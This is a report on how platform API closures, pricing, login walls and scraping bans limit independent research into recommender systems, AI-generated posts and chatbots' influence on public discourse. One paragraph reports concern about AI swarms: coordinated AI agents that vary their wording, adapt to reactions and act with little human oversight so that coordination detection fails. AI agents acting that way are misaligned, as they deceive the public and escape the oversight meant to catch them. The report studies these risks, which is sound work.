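# Platform restrictions on data access and independent research into AI's effects on public discourse

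## What outside researchers study and the data they need

Independent researchers, working outside the technology companies, study how automated systems change what the public sees, says and believes. University researchers do much of this work, alongside journalists and civil-society groups. They study recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees on platforms such as Facebook or TikTok; AI models that write posts or run accounts; and chatbots that people consult for information. Most of the evidence of these systems' effects is stored on the companies' own servers, so outsiders have to rely on the data that companies release or that researchers manage to collect.

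Outside researchers' access to platform data has been shrinking, according to *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, prepared for the government. Companies now offer fewer data tools, and researchers who collect pages automatically face more legal risk. Katharine Dommett, a professor of digital politics who contributed to the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), complains that researchers cannot answer basic questions such as who is active in an election campaign or whether a piece of campaign material is a deepfake.

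### Ranking by recommender systems

A platform holds far more posts than any user will scroll through, so its recommender system scores the available posts, picks some and puts them in order, usually by predicting what that user will respond to. If a researcher wants to know whether the feed favoured one party before an election, counting the party's posts in the feed is weak evidence, because the party may simply have posted more, or the users in the study may follow more of its candidates. The researcher needs several records for the same people over the same weeks: which posts were available to show them, which posts the system showed each person and in what order, what labels those posts carried (a fact-check note, a content warning, an "AI-generated" mark), and what each person did next, including scrolling past.

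Researchers can study the effect of a post's position in the feed separately from its content. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment with 585 participants, varied the rank of the same set of posts in screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked people which ones they would engage with. Screenshots give the experimenter exact control over position, but participants are not actually using Reddit. Behaviour is also hard to interpret. An earlier study by Glenski and colleagues found that users voted on posts without clicking through to them 73% of the time, so a vote is poor evidence that anybody read the post.

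Even a complete set of these records shows only correlations. To learn what the ranking caused, someone has to change it for some users and leave it alone for others. In 2023, a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published such experiments, including one in which Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that a later independent analysis found Meta had temporarily altered its algorithms because of the 2020 US presidential election, while the research was under way. The published work did not disclose this, so it made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. Outside researchers therefore also need a dated log of changes to the ranking software, or they may mistake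 an unusual month for a typical one.

### Posts and accounts that AI produces

Researchers studying AI-generated posts must first identify them. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting information operations on Telegram, reports that software for detecting machine-written text has limited reliability on short social-media posts in several languages. Platforms may hold better information. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the data platforms send to users' browsers includes fields whose names suggest AI detection, but the platforms' tools for researchers omit these fields.

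Much detection therefore works on groups of accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that if many accounts behave so alike that coincidence is implausible, somebody is probably running them together. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts exposed this way by their identical content, synchronized posting and synthetic voices. Schroeder and colleagues worry that this approach will stop working against AI swarms, which they define as sets of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and pursue a common goal with little human oversight. These agents vary their tone and content and adapt to the reactions they get, so they never need to post the same sentence twice.

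Researchers also ask for so much data because they need it to detect coordination, since a single post from a coordinated network can look ordinary. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) used a full archive of the posts that X, formerly Twitter, had classed as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They found 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts, which had published about 495 million posts. Nearly a quarter of these posts were remarks on everyday topics such as the weather and food, and another 18% were praise and good wishes. The most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, usernames and spacing. The median account stayed active for about 1.8 days.

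A template with 65 million copies would turn up in almost any sample, but a sample can easily miss a smaller network. If twenty accounts each post the same sentence once, a researcher with a random 1% of the platform's posts has less than a 2% chance of having the two copies needed to notice the repetition. Researchers can also miss a network by collecting too late. X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts by the time Ichikawa and colleagues looked them up, so a team that started collecting then would have found most of the network gone.

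However, the volume of posts is a poor measure of influence. Political claims made up 0.038% of what these accounts posted, and in the large cascades that Ichikawa and colleagues could trace, most reactions came from other coordinated accounts. Their method also depends on repeated wording, so it misses text that AI has reworded.

Finding the posts does not show whether they changed anyone's mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Outside the laboratory, the review found limited evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or that it works well compared with human-written material. One possible reason is that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.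 How reassuring this is depends on how many real people the posts reached, a figure the platforms hold.

### Chatbots as sources of information

Conversations with chatbots are not ordinarily posted publicly, and any transcript is stored in the user's account and on the company's servers. To test whether a chatbot influenced a user, researchers need the question, the full answer, the order in which it presented sources or options, the model version, and some information about the user. They need any label on the answer, such as a notice of sponsored content, which many companies have begun to place in AI chats. They also need some measure of what the user believed or did afterwards.

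Laboratory evidence on that last point is fairly strong. In one experiment with 76,977 participants, listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI models shifted views on policy issues by 12 percentage points. In another, with 2,190 participants, three turns of conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the experimenters in the conspiracy study told the model to persuade. Voters who ask a chatbot about a candidate usually give no such instruction, and outsiders have no representative record of such conversations.

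Chatbots are now also built into the older systems. Pierri and colleagues cite ChatGPT in Microsoft's search engine Bing and Grok on X. A Grok reply can answer one user's question and also appear as a post in other people's feeds, in which case a researcher has to track both roles.

### Ways of collecting the data

An API, or application programming interface, lets a program request data from a platform in bulk. A researcher's script might request every public post from a given week that contains a candidate's name, and receive a structured file in return. Research APIs, such as the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API, are open only to researchers the platform has approved.

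Scraping is the automated collection of data from the pages or apps that ordinary users see. In data donation, users give researchers their own platform data or a record of what they saw. A sockpuppet account is an account that researchers create and run to record what the platform shows it. Bekavac and Mayer used two, one on TikTok and one on Instagram, and captured the recommended posts in the order they arrived.

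Experts convened by the Open Data Institute and the Data Transfer Initiative in March 2026 concluded that no single approach reliably delivers the quality or volume of data that research needs. Scraping can collect public posts in quantity but does not reveal who saw them. Data donation captures real people's experience, but recruiting them is slow and the panels tend to be small. Sockpuppet accounts accurately record the order of posts and the labels on them, but can't show whether those posts change beliefs, because no real person is behind the account.

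### Public posts and exposure data

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) defines public platform data as the content, data and information on platforms that anyone can access. Exposure data records who saw what. Platforms publish some totals, such as a video's view count, but they have never published exposure data for individual users.

Total view counts don't show how exposure was spread across users. A million views may mean a million people who each saw a post once, or ten thousand people who each saw it a hundred times. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Someone with only the agency's posts and their total reach could easily have assumed a much broader audience.

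*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) shows roughly how much outsiders can learn without exposure data. The researchers persuaded 1,115 American users to donate lists of the public pages and groups they followed, 251,220 in all. They then drew a 10% sample of these pages and groups and retrieved 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023 through CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for public content that capped how many pages and groups they could track. Political content made up about 18% of what the users had subscribed to.

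Zaman and colleagues call this potential exposure. Meta reported that followed sources supplied only 30–40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022. Even among posts from the pages these people followed, ranking software selected which ones they saw. The political share of their actual feeds could therefore be higher or lower than the 18% measured across what they chose to follow.

Exposure data is also sensitive, since a list of everything a person has seen can reveal a lot about their politics, health and worries. Ofcom reports that researchers argue they need individual-level data to understand online harms, but that supplying it raises problems of privacy, data protection and business risk.

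### From Cambridge Analytica to the EU's access rules

The privacy worry goes back to 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality-quiz app. Facebook's API at the time also gave the app data about its users' friends, most of whom had not consented. An academic had built the app, so the scandal directly affected university research. Facebook cut back its APIs that year, and when Zaman and colleagues later built a donation app, they had to justify each permission in a manual review.

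Researchers often studied Twitter because its data stayed comparatively open. *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research*, the concluding chapter of a volume on social media and democracy, acknowledges that the vast majority of the studies the volume covers used Twitter data, though not because scholars agreed that Twitter mattered most politically. Platforms then began to close their open interfaces, which produced what Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, calls a "post-API" environment. Over the same years, the EU legislated for data access in steps that the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce and Pierri and colleagues trace.

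- 2018: The Cambridge Analytica affair becomes public, and Facebook restricts its APIs.
- 2021: Twitter opens a free API for academic researchers.
- November 2022: The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law whose Article 40 gives researchers rights to platform data, enters into force.
- 2023: Twitter withdraws its free academic API, and Reddit restricts its own interface.
- February 2024: The DSA becomes fully applicable.
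- August 2024: Meta closes CrowdTangle.
- July 2025: The European Commission adopts the delegated act that sets out how researchers request non-public data.

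## API closures, prices and technical blocks

A company that offers an API decides who may use it and how much data they may collect. A researcher registers an application and receives a key, a string of characters that their script sends with every request. The company's server checks which plan, or tier, the key belongs to, then returns the requested posts or rejects the request. The company can cancel a key or close a whole tier at any time.

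Most tiers come with a rate limit, which slows a study by capping the requests a script can send per minute, and a quota, which can stop a study by capping what the script can retrieve in a month. Under X's former entry-level plan, a user who reached the cap lost access for the rest of the month, according to heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*. A team that used up its quota on posts about a televised debate could not have collected posts about a vote later that month. Quotas also count everything the server returns, including data the researcher later discards. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the comments under a few celebrity posts can use up the 500,000-comment quota in Meta's research tool.

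### Twitter's free tier and X's prices

Companies mostly built their APIs for commercial developers, and researchers benefited as a side effect. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, name Twitter as the notable exception because it had a tier for academics. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) on X, thousands of academics used this tier, which let them retrieve 10 million posts a month for free from any point in the platform's history. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free academic access, and it closed the tier that spring. Its "Pro" tier then allowed 1 million posts a month for $5,000.

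Suppose a team needs 30 million posts to study a national election:

| Access | Monthly limit | Price | Time needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tier, until spring 2023 | 10 million posts | Free | 3 months | $0 |
| Pro tier, from 2023 | 1 million posts | $5,000 a month | 30 months | $150,000 |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | 3 million posts | $0.005 a post | 10 months | $150,000 |

The last row shows X's current system. In 2026 X replaced its flat plans with prepaid credits. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) documents the change using the company's developer terms. In July 2026 X charged half a cent for each post retrieved, the same price per post as the Pro tier. By late November X had set the monthly cap at 3 million posts. A large study therefore finishes sooner than under the Pro tier but costs the same. Small studies have become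 cheaper. Retrieving 10,000 posts costs $50, whereas Mimizuka and colleagues give a price of $100 under the 2023 plans.

Other charges make it expensive to study networks and change over time. X charges one cent for each follower on a list, so mapping the followers of an account with a million followers costs $10,000. Retrieving the same post twice in one day incurs only one charge, but X charges again the next day. A team that checks 100,000 posts daily for 30 days, to see how likes and replies build up, pays $15,000 and uses its whole monthly allowance. X charges people a lower rate, a tenth of a cent, to retrieve their own data, but only if they own the app that makes the request, so a study that collected posts from a thousand volunteers through one app would not qualify.

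These prices make the largest studies unaffordable. Ichikawa and colleagues found a network of coordinated Chinese-language accounts that had published about 495 million posts. Buying those posts at the pay-per-use rate would cost nearly $2.5 million and, under the cap, take almost 14 years. That cost excludes the much larger archive that the researchers searched to find the network.

Anyone who needs more than the cap allows must negotiate an Enterprise contract, and X doesn't publish the price. In 2023 these contracts cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to a letter reported by Nieman Lab from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' right to study technology companies. The letter also described the loss of the Decahose, which had given researchers cheap access to a live random sample of 10% of all tweets, or roughly a billion a month. The most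 expensive Enterprise plan offered 80% fewer tweets at about 400 times the price.

X also takes applications from researchers who claim the DSA's right to publicly accessible data; the European Commission has found that the fees X charged such researchers broke that law. Between 28 August 2023 and 8 May 2024, X approved 12 researchers. It gave them the Pro tier's quota for about six months, or roughly 6 million posts, a fifth of what the election study above would need. One researcher asked for access until September 2026 and got it until 30 June 2024. X told an applicant that it periodically reassesses longer projects to check that access is still necessary and proportionate. By July 2024 X had not given anyone a larger quota, although an industry expert told the Commission that doing so would be neither complicated nor costly.

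Some of the data researchers lost could not be bought. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified ads through an API field that named the application used to send each tweet. During data collection, Twitter cut off both the researchers' free access and that field. They could have paid for more tweets, but not for the information that showed which tweets were ads.

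### Reddit and CrowdTangle

Reddit announced its own charges in April 2023, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would keep free access (Fortune, 2023). The charge was $0.24 per 1,000 requests, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Applications that logged in and sent fewer than 100 requests a minute paid nothing. That limit allows about 144,000 requests a day, and one request can return many posts, so most academic projects would have fitted within it. Above the limit, Reddit was also far cheaper than X, which charges $5 for 1,000 posts.

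From June 2023, Reddit counted services as commercial if they carried advertising, charged subscriptions, sold research or data, or used Reddit posts to train AI models, according to Search Engine Journal. Reddit exempted non-commercial researchers. When Twitter's free tier closed, Reddit was the most popular alternative among the researchers who planned to move.

Reddit is withdrawing this access too. In August 2026 the company said it would "continue to support limited public API access" while gradually restricting new requests, but on 30 September it announced an end date. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit stopped accepting requests for access on 31 October, will begin cutting off unregistered users on 12 January 2027, and will close public access for everyone else in March. Developers can move to Devvit, Reddit's platform for apps,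 or sign an agreement with the company.

Academics may still be able to get Reddit data. Data365's *Reddit API Pricing 2026* describes Reddit for Researchers, a programme that is free for a limited period to non-commercial academic projects that Reddit approves. Data365 sells social-media data, so it is not a neutral source on Reddit's terms. Under the 2023 rules, a small project could rely on a published threshold, but Reddit now assesses each project. Mimizuka and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not designated Reddit under the DSA's strictest rules, which give researchers a legal claim to data.

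Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 without offering a paid version. The tool had mainly covered pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers, and Meta could refuse access to anyone. The Meta Content Library replaced it. Mimizuka and colleagues ran a survey shortly before the closure and received 180 responses. Fifteen people already had access to CrowdTangle and four had access to the Content Library. Twelve said the Library's application process had put them off applying. These are small numbers from volunteers, but they suggest that many CrowdTangle users had not moved to the Library before CrowdTangle closed.

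### Login walls and crawler blocking

Researchers without an API can try scraping instead, but platforms have made this harder as well.

A login wall hides pages from anyone without an account. On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become a mainly logged-in service, although the homepage will stay open, according to Fischer (2026), *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that nearly 59% of Reddit's daily users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026. Reddit will test the change first in some markets outside the United States. Researchers who log in tie every page request to an account that the platform can suspend, and to terms of service that the account holder has accepted. Logging in can also bias the data, because the platform may tailor what it shows to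 that account's history.

On 13 November, Reddit stopped supporting RSS feeds, which were a simpler way to collect its data. A feed lists a page's newest items, and software can check it without logging in. A researcher could use one to keep a running record of new posts in a community. Reddit said scrapers were abusing the feeds, and it offered a substitute only to moderators who need alerts about their own communities.

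Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers, programs that collect web pages, may and may not fetch. The file cannot block a crawler, so its operator decides whether to comply. In 2024 Reddit rewrote its file to refuse most crawlers, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the new version "a signal" to those without an agreement. A university ethics board may well treat that signal as binding and keep its researchers from collecting the data, while a less scrupulous company could ignore it.

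Bot detection software can block automated collection. It checks each visitor's network address, browser details and clicking speed, and sends suspicious visitors a puzzle or an error page. A script can collect part of the data before the software detects it, which leaves gaps that are hard to spot. If the software flags fast or repetitive requests, for instance, the gaps will cluster in the busiest threads.

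Website owners can also buy crawler blocking from network companies such as Cloudflare, whose servers stand between a site and its visitors. These services recognise known crawlers by name and unknown ones by their behaviour, but neither method reveals what the operator will do with the pages. A doctoral student's script and an AI company's crawler both request thousands of pages in a short time, and the student's script is less likely to be on a list of approved crawlers. Academics and AI developers also both use the free web archive published by Common Crawl, a non-profit, so a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler to avoid AI training also removes its pages from a source that researchers rely on.

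### Cancelled studies and publication counts

In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil-society researchers at the request of Reuters. The Reuters story, carried by The Japan Times (2023), reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Some told Reuters that they could no longer trace false information during fast-moving events such as Hamas's attack on Israel and the Israeli airstrikes in Gaza. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their work. In July X had sued a group that had documented hate speech on the platform, so price was probably not the only thing deterring researchers.

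The figure of 100 shows that the closure did damage, but not how much. The coalition campaigns for research access, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. "Changed" also covers any study that moved to another platform and finished there. The coalition's earlier list of over 250 projects shows only which ones researchers expected to suffer.

Megan Brown reported in a 2024 conference talk that about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved, based on responses from 168 research groups, according to a summary on snurb.info, the blog of the media scholar Axel Bruns. The sample is almost the same size as the coalition's and the question is the same, so this is probably a further analysis of the same survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

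Josephine Lukito, who worked on the survey, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) that Botometer had effectively stopped working without the API. Other researchers had used the Indiana University software to detect automated Twitter accounts, and Musk had cited it when discussing the number of bots on the platform. Lukito also doubted the value of studies that continued with the small paid allowances, because researchers could not generalise from so few posts.

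Publication counts don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. The number published each year had typically grown by about 25%, but according to a summary of the paper, it rose by only 0.6% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. The researchers searched by keyword, and 80–97% of the records in hand-checked samples were relevant, which is accurate enough to show a change this large.

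It is harder to say how much of the fall the closure caused. Murtfeldt and colleagues think that much of the 2024 work used data collected before the shutdown. If so, the count understates the damage, and later years should be worse. But some researchers may have stopped studying X because they thought it mattered less after Musk bought it, and they would have stopped even if the data had stayed free.

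Longer-term data suggest that Twitter's dominance was fading before the 2023 API closure. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to ICWSM, a leading conference on social-media research. Twitter appeared in 45.7% of them in 2012–2016, its peak, and in 24.8% in 2022–2026. Since the peak came well before 2023, the closure cannot explain the whole decline. In 2026, Twitter appeared in 15.6% of contributions and Reddit in 16.1%. Saha and Chandrasekharan stress that these figures count mentions, and a paper can mention a platform without using its data.

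Some researchers saw an advantage in the shift. One told Research Professional News that he was "in a way" happy to see people leave Twitter, because they might build better tools for studying platforms such as TikTok. His view was reasonable, given how much the field had relied on a single platform. So far, though, researchers publishing at ICWSM have concentrated on Reddit, just before it closes its public API. Mastodon and Bluesky, newer networks built on open technical standards, each appeared in three of the 186 contributions in 2026.

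### The reasons platforms give

Facebook restricted data access in 2018 to protect privacy, which was a good reason to stop apps from taking data about users' friends. But according to Mimizuka and colleagues, the restrictions ended every systematic way of collecting Facebook data that complied with the company's terms. Privacy also does little to explain X's prices, since a fee doesn't protect users whose posts are sold to anyone who pays it. Privacy is a fair reason to vet anyone who receives bulk data, whether researchers or paying customers, and to make them store it securely, because their copies can outlast posts that users have deleted.

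In 2023 Reddit emphasised cost, saying it spent "multi-millions of dollars" a year on third-party apps' access to its data (Michigan Public, 2023). Huffman said the company could "no longer subsidize commercial entities" that used data on a large scale. This was a reasonable complaint about popular apps with huge numbers of users, and Reddit addressed it by charging them and exempting researchers. Cost is a weaker reason to close the free tier in 2027, because a rate limit already limits the load a research project can create. Closing an API can even increase the load if users turn to scraping, since a scraper may fetch a whole web page to obtain a few lines of text.

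The companies' concern about AI training is more substantial. Developers of large language models need enormous amounts of human writing, and Mimizuka and colleagues list this demand among the main causes of the closures since 2023. In a response published by the University of Minnesota in 2023, computer scientist Stevie Chancellor agreed that some companies exploit Reddit's data for profit, but argued that researchers and students should still have free and easy access. Reddit's terms at the time made the same distinction. Enforcing it is harder, because applicants can lie about their purpose and datasets can leak after researchers receive them. Checking applicants and restricting what they may pass on would reduce both risks, and the existence of Reddit for Researchers suggests that the company considers this workable on some scale.

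Licensing gives platforms a direct financial reason to remove free copies, because a buyer has less reason to pay for text that is also available through a free API or an open feed. Reddit sells access to its posts to Google and OpenAI, among others. The developer site Tech for Dev puts Reddit's income from AI licences at about $130 million in 2024, an unofficial figure that gives only a rough idea of scale. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that Reddit kept its existing data agreements when it announced the end of public access. Huffman gave three reasons for the login wall: a better user experience, a stronger advertising business and protection from scrapers. In the critical commentary *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) finds only two of the three believable and blames pressure to make more money for shareholders.

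Licensing is the reason that best fits what Reddit has done, because it explains why paying customers keep the data while the general public loses it. It doesn't justify shutting out academics, because a research group that may not resell the posts or train a commercial model on them takes no sales away from Reddit. Mimizuka and colleagues suggest that platforms have little incentive to share data when the findings may embarrass them, a motive the companies don't mention. The closures are consistent with that motive but don't prove it, since a company interested only in licence fees would have closed the same interfaces.

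## Scraping bans and penalties in terms of service

A platform's terms of service are a contract, unlike a robots.txt file, which is only a request. If a researcher has accepted terms that ban scraping, the company can close their account or sue them for breach, even if every post they collected was public.

### How the contract binds a researcher

Acceptance is clearest when someone ticks a box or clicks "I agree". Many sites instead print a line near the sign-up button stating that anyone who continues accepts the linked terms, and US courts look closely at that screen. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to hold a customer to the terms of ClassPass, a fitness-subscription company. According to Fenwick's *That’s a Wrap*, the notice was not conspicuous enough and the customer had not clearly agreed. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit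 Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes a later case in which another customer lost a similar argument. She had clicked a button on a sign-up screen that set the link to the terms apart in bold, underlined type. A researcher's obligations can therefore depend on how the sign-up page was designed when they joined.

Under X's November 2024 terms, reproduced in its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), using the service counts as acceptance, even without a click. Whether that binds someone without an account depends largely on whether they knew about the terms. McCarthy writes in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that scrapers have historically been liable if they knew a site banned scraping and did it anyway, whether or not they were logged in. Researchers who study platforms would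 struggle to deny knowing about the ban. Using software to collect the data may not protect them either. In 2007 a Colorado court let a website owner pursue a contract claim against the Internet Archive for copying her site, according to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions. She argued that copying the site amounted to accepting her terms, which included fees for copying.

A January 2024 ruling made it much more important whether a scraper is logged in. Meta had sued Bright Data, a large commercial scraping company, and Judge Edward Chen found no evidence that it had scraped while logged in. He read the terms of Facebook and Instagram as covering only "users", meaning account holders, so they did not apply to a visitor who collected public pages without logging in. McCarthy explains that the judge relied partly on a sentence Meta had deleted. Facebook's 2009 terms applied to anyone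 using the site, registered or not, so the company evidently knew how to write such a rule.

The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and companies can change their terms. In its January 2025 terms, Meta extended its ban to automated collection by people who are not logged in. Under X's terms, any use of the platform already counts as acceptance, but to enforce them against a logged-out visitor, a court would still have to find that the visitor had notice of the terms and agreed to them.

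Closing an account before scraping may not release a user from the scraping ban. Bright Data closed its accounts first, and Meta argued that the ban still applied after the contract ended. Judge Chen refused to read the ban as lasting forever. X's 2024 terms also keep the scraping ban and the damages clause in force after a user leaves, with no end date, so a former user could likewise object that they can't last forever.

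### X's ban and its price per million posts

Before September 2023, Twitter's terms forbade scraping but allowed crawling in some circumstances (Fortune, 2023), and crawlers had to follow the site's robots.txt file (TechRadar, *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping*). The new terms banned scraping and crawling "in any form, for any purpose" without X's prior written consent. They contain no general exception for academic work. The European Commission has since found that the ban breaches the DSA when X applies it to researchers entitled to public data.

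In November 2024 X added liquidated damages, a sum set in advance for breach of contract, to its terms of service. Anyone who breaks the terms and requests, views or accesses more than a million posts in any 24-hour period owes $15,000 per million posts, or €15,000 for users in the EU and the UK. Reaching that volume takes almost 12 posts a second for a full day, which nobody does by hand.

A team that scraped 3 million posts on the day of a televised debate would owe X $45,000. Buying the same posts through X's pay-per-use API would cost $15,000, if the team had not already used any of its monthly allowance. If the team scraped 750,000 posts a day for four days, the clause would not apply, but the team would still be in breach and X could sue for any loss it could prove. The clause doesn't specify how to charge for part of a million, so the charge for 2.5 million posts could be either $30,000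 or $37,500.

The debt is also "joint and several", so X can demand the whole sum from any one of the people responsible. If a doctoral student runs the scraper and a colleague supplies the software for that purpose, X could collect all $45,000 from the colleague, who would then have to recover a share from the student. The 2024 clause covered anyone who "induce[d] or facilitate[d]" a breach, which could have included a programmer who published a general-purpose tool without knowing how others used it.

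X narrowed its liquidated damages clause in January 2026. The clause now covers people who "induce or knowingly facilitate" a breach, according to the text recorded in *Liquidated Damages for High-Volume Post Access* by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. The change makes the programmer safer, but not a supervisor who approves the scraping. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares the two versions and finds the same ban and the same rate of damages.

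The January version also changed the deadlines for lawsuits outside Europe. The 2024 terms required users to start any claim within a year but set no such deadline for X. According to X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), either side now has one year to bring a claim under federal law and two years to bring one under state law. Breach of contract is ordinarily a state-law claim, so X would usually have two years to sue a scraper for damages.

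X's current terms took effect on 9 October 2026. ConductAtlas reports that they retain the $15,000 clause, and the summary of changes in X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to it or to the scraping ban. For users outside Europe and the UK, Texas courts hear disputes under Texas law, with arbitration as a fallback. Both sides give up jury trials where the law permits.

### Valid estimate or unenforceable penalty

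Courts generally let the parties to a contract agree on damages in advance, but they don't let one party punish the other. The leading Texas case is *Atrium Medical Center, LP v. Houston Red C LLC*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2020 and which concerned a hospital's laundry contract. X would have to show that the harm from scraping was difficult to estimate when the contract was made, and that $15,000 per million posts was a reasonable forecast of it. If X succeeded, the researcher could still avoid paying that sum by proving an "unbridgeable discrepancy" between it and X's actual loss. X's terms describe the sum as a reasonable estimate and "not a penalty", but under Texas law that description does not make the clause enforceable if it operates as a penalty.

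X has a respectable case for the charge. Scraping uses server capacity, forces the company to spend money on detection, and can reduce licence sales, and X can't know in advance who will scrape or where the copies will end up. The charge also rises with the number of posts, so it bears some relation to the scale of the breach. In 2007 a federal court in California accepted similar reasoning when it enforced a charge of $50 per spam message in MySpace's terms. Samson, in *MySpace, Inc. v. The Globe.com, Inc*, reports that the judge counted bandwidth, monitoring, legal fees and lost goodwill among the costs. The court applied the charge to messages sent after MySpace added it, including those from accounts opened earlier.

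The MySpace judge had a benchmark, however, because federal law already set damages of $25 to $300 per unsolicited message. For copied posts, the obvious benchmark is X's own price list, which favours the researcher. X charged $5,000 per million posts when it wrote the clause and charges the same now, so the damages are three times the price. Bulk buyers paid even less, roughly $1,000 per million on the largest Enterprise plan in 2023. The court in *Atrium* noted that it had earlier struck down a clause requiring a multiple of actual damages, and X's clause does much the same if the lost fee is X's real loss.

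A researcher can also object that X charges one rate for very different breaches. A rival that resells posts may take customers from X, but a student who could never have afforded the API does not. Texas courts distrust clauses that ignore such differences. The Texas Civil Justice League reports that a Dallas appeals court struck down a one-size-fits-all clause under which an employee owed $20,000 for leaving early. X also reserves the right to claim damages beyond the fixed sum, which makes it hard to call that sum an estimate of its loss.

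The outcome would probably depend on what the court counted as actual loss. In an earlier case described in *Atrium*, the Texas court refused to enforce damages of about $29 million, nearly five times the actual loss of about $6 million. A court might enforce damages of three times the lost API fees. But the gap would be far larger if the court counted only the cost of serving the pages to someone who would never have bought them. *Atrium* helps X on this point because the court let the laundry company recover lost profit as well as its expenses.

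The researcher would have to prove the size of the gap between the sum in X's clause and X's actual loss, largely from figures that X holds, which can take a long time. In *Marathon Oil Co. v. Mercuria Energy America, LLC*, the parties' estimates of the actual loss ranged from nothing to $26.5 million, and in October 2025 the Texas Business Court judge could not settle enforceability before trial. The argument that X's clause is a penalty seems the stronger one when the defendant is a non-commercial researcher, but few academics could afford to litigate it. MySpace's opponent settled, reportedly for over $2.5 million, according to FindLaw.

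Under X's European terms, disputes go to Irish courts, which similarly ask whether the sum was a genuine advance estimate of loss. EU law also protects consumers from unfair contract terms, and X acknowledges in its October 2026 terms that choosing Irish law does not remove protections that users cannot waive in their own country. But university researchers who collect data for work may not count as consumers, so the people most likely to need this protection may not have it.

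### Other platforms' terms

Meta, TikTok, Reddit and YouTube also restrict automated collection. At the time of the Bright Data ruling, Meta's terms banned collecting data "using automated means" and helping others to do so, according to JD Supra's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*. TikTok's terms have long barred automated scripts that collect information, although the company rewrote all its US terms in January 2026, according to Open Terms Archive (2026). Reddit has allowed crawling that follows its robots.txt file but required written consent for scraping. The file now disallows most crawlers, so this permission is of little use to most researchers. YouTube requires written permission for automated collection, except by public search engines.

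X's terms set the damages for a breach in advance. ConductAtlas found no comparable clause at any of the 352 platforms in its comparison. The other companies would have to prove their losses from a researcher's scraping, which is difficult if the researcher only read public pages and published a paper.

### Contracts for approved researchers

Researchers who use an official API avoid the scraping ban but must accept a second contract, which is usually stricter. It can limit what they share, let the company see their findings before publication, and make them responsible for legal claims arising from their work.

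Limits on sharing make it harder for other scientists to check a result. X's developer rules have generally let researchers share lists of post ID numbers but not large sets of the posts themselves. Anyone who wants to repeat an analysis of a million posts must pay $5,000 at current prices to retrieve them again, and will not get the posts that users have since deleted. Some contracts also require researchers to delete data. These rules do protect users who delete their posts.

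Review before publication is harder to defend. TikTok's first Research API terms, in 2023, asked researchers to send the company their papers at least 30 days before publication. TikTok shortened the period after researchers objected. A company may have a legitimate reason to check a draft for personal data, but the review also gives it time to prepare a rebuttal. In 2021 a group at Princeton University turned down a Facebook dataset on political advertising because the contract let the company review drafts for confidential information. The researchers asked whether this could include details of how Facebook targets ads, which was the subject of their study, and received no clear assurance. Facebook told them the contract was not negotiable.

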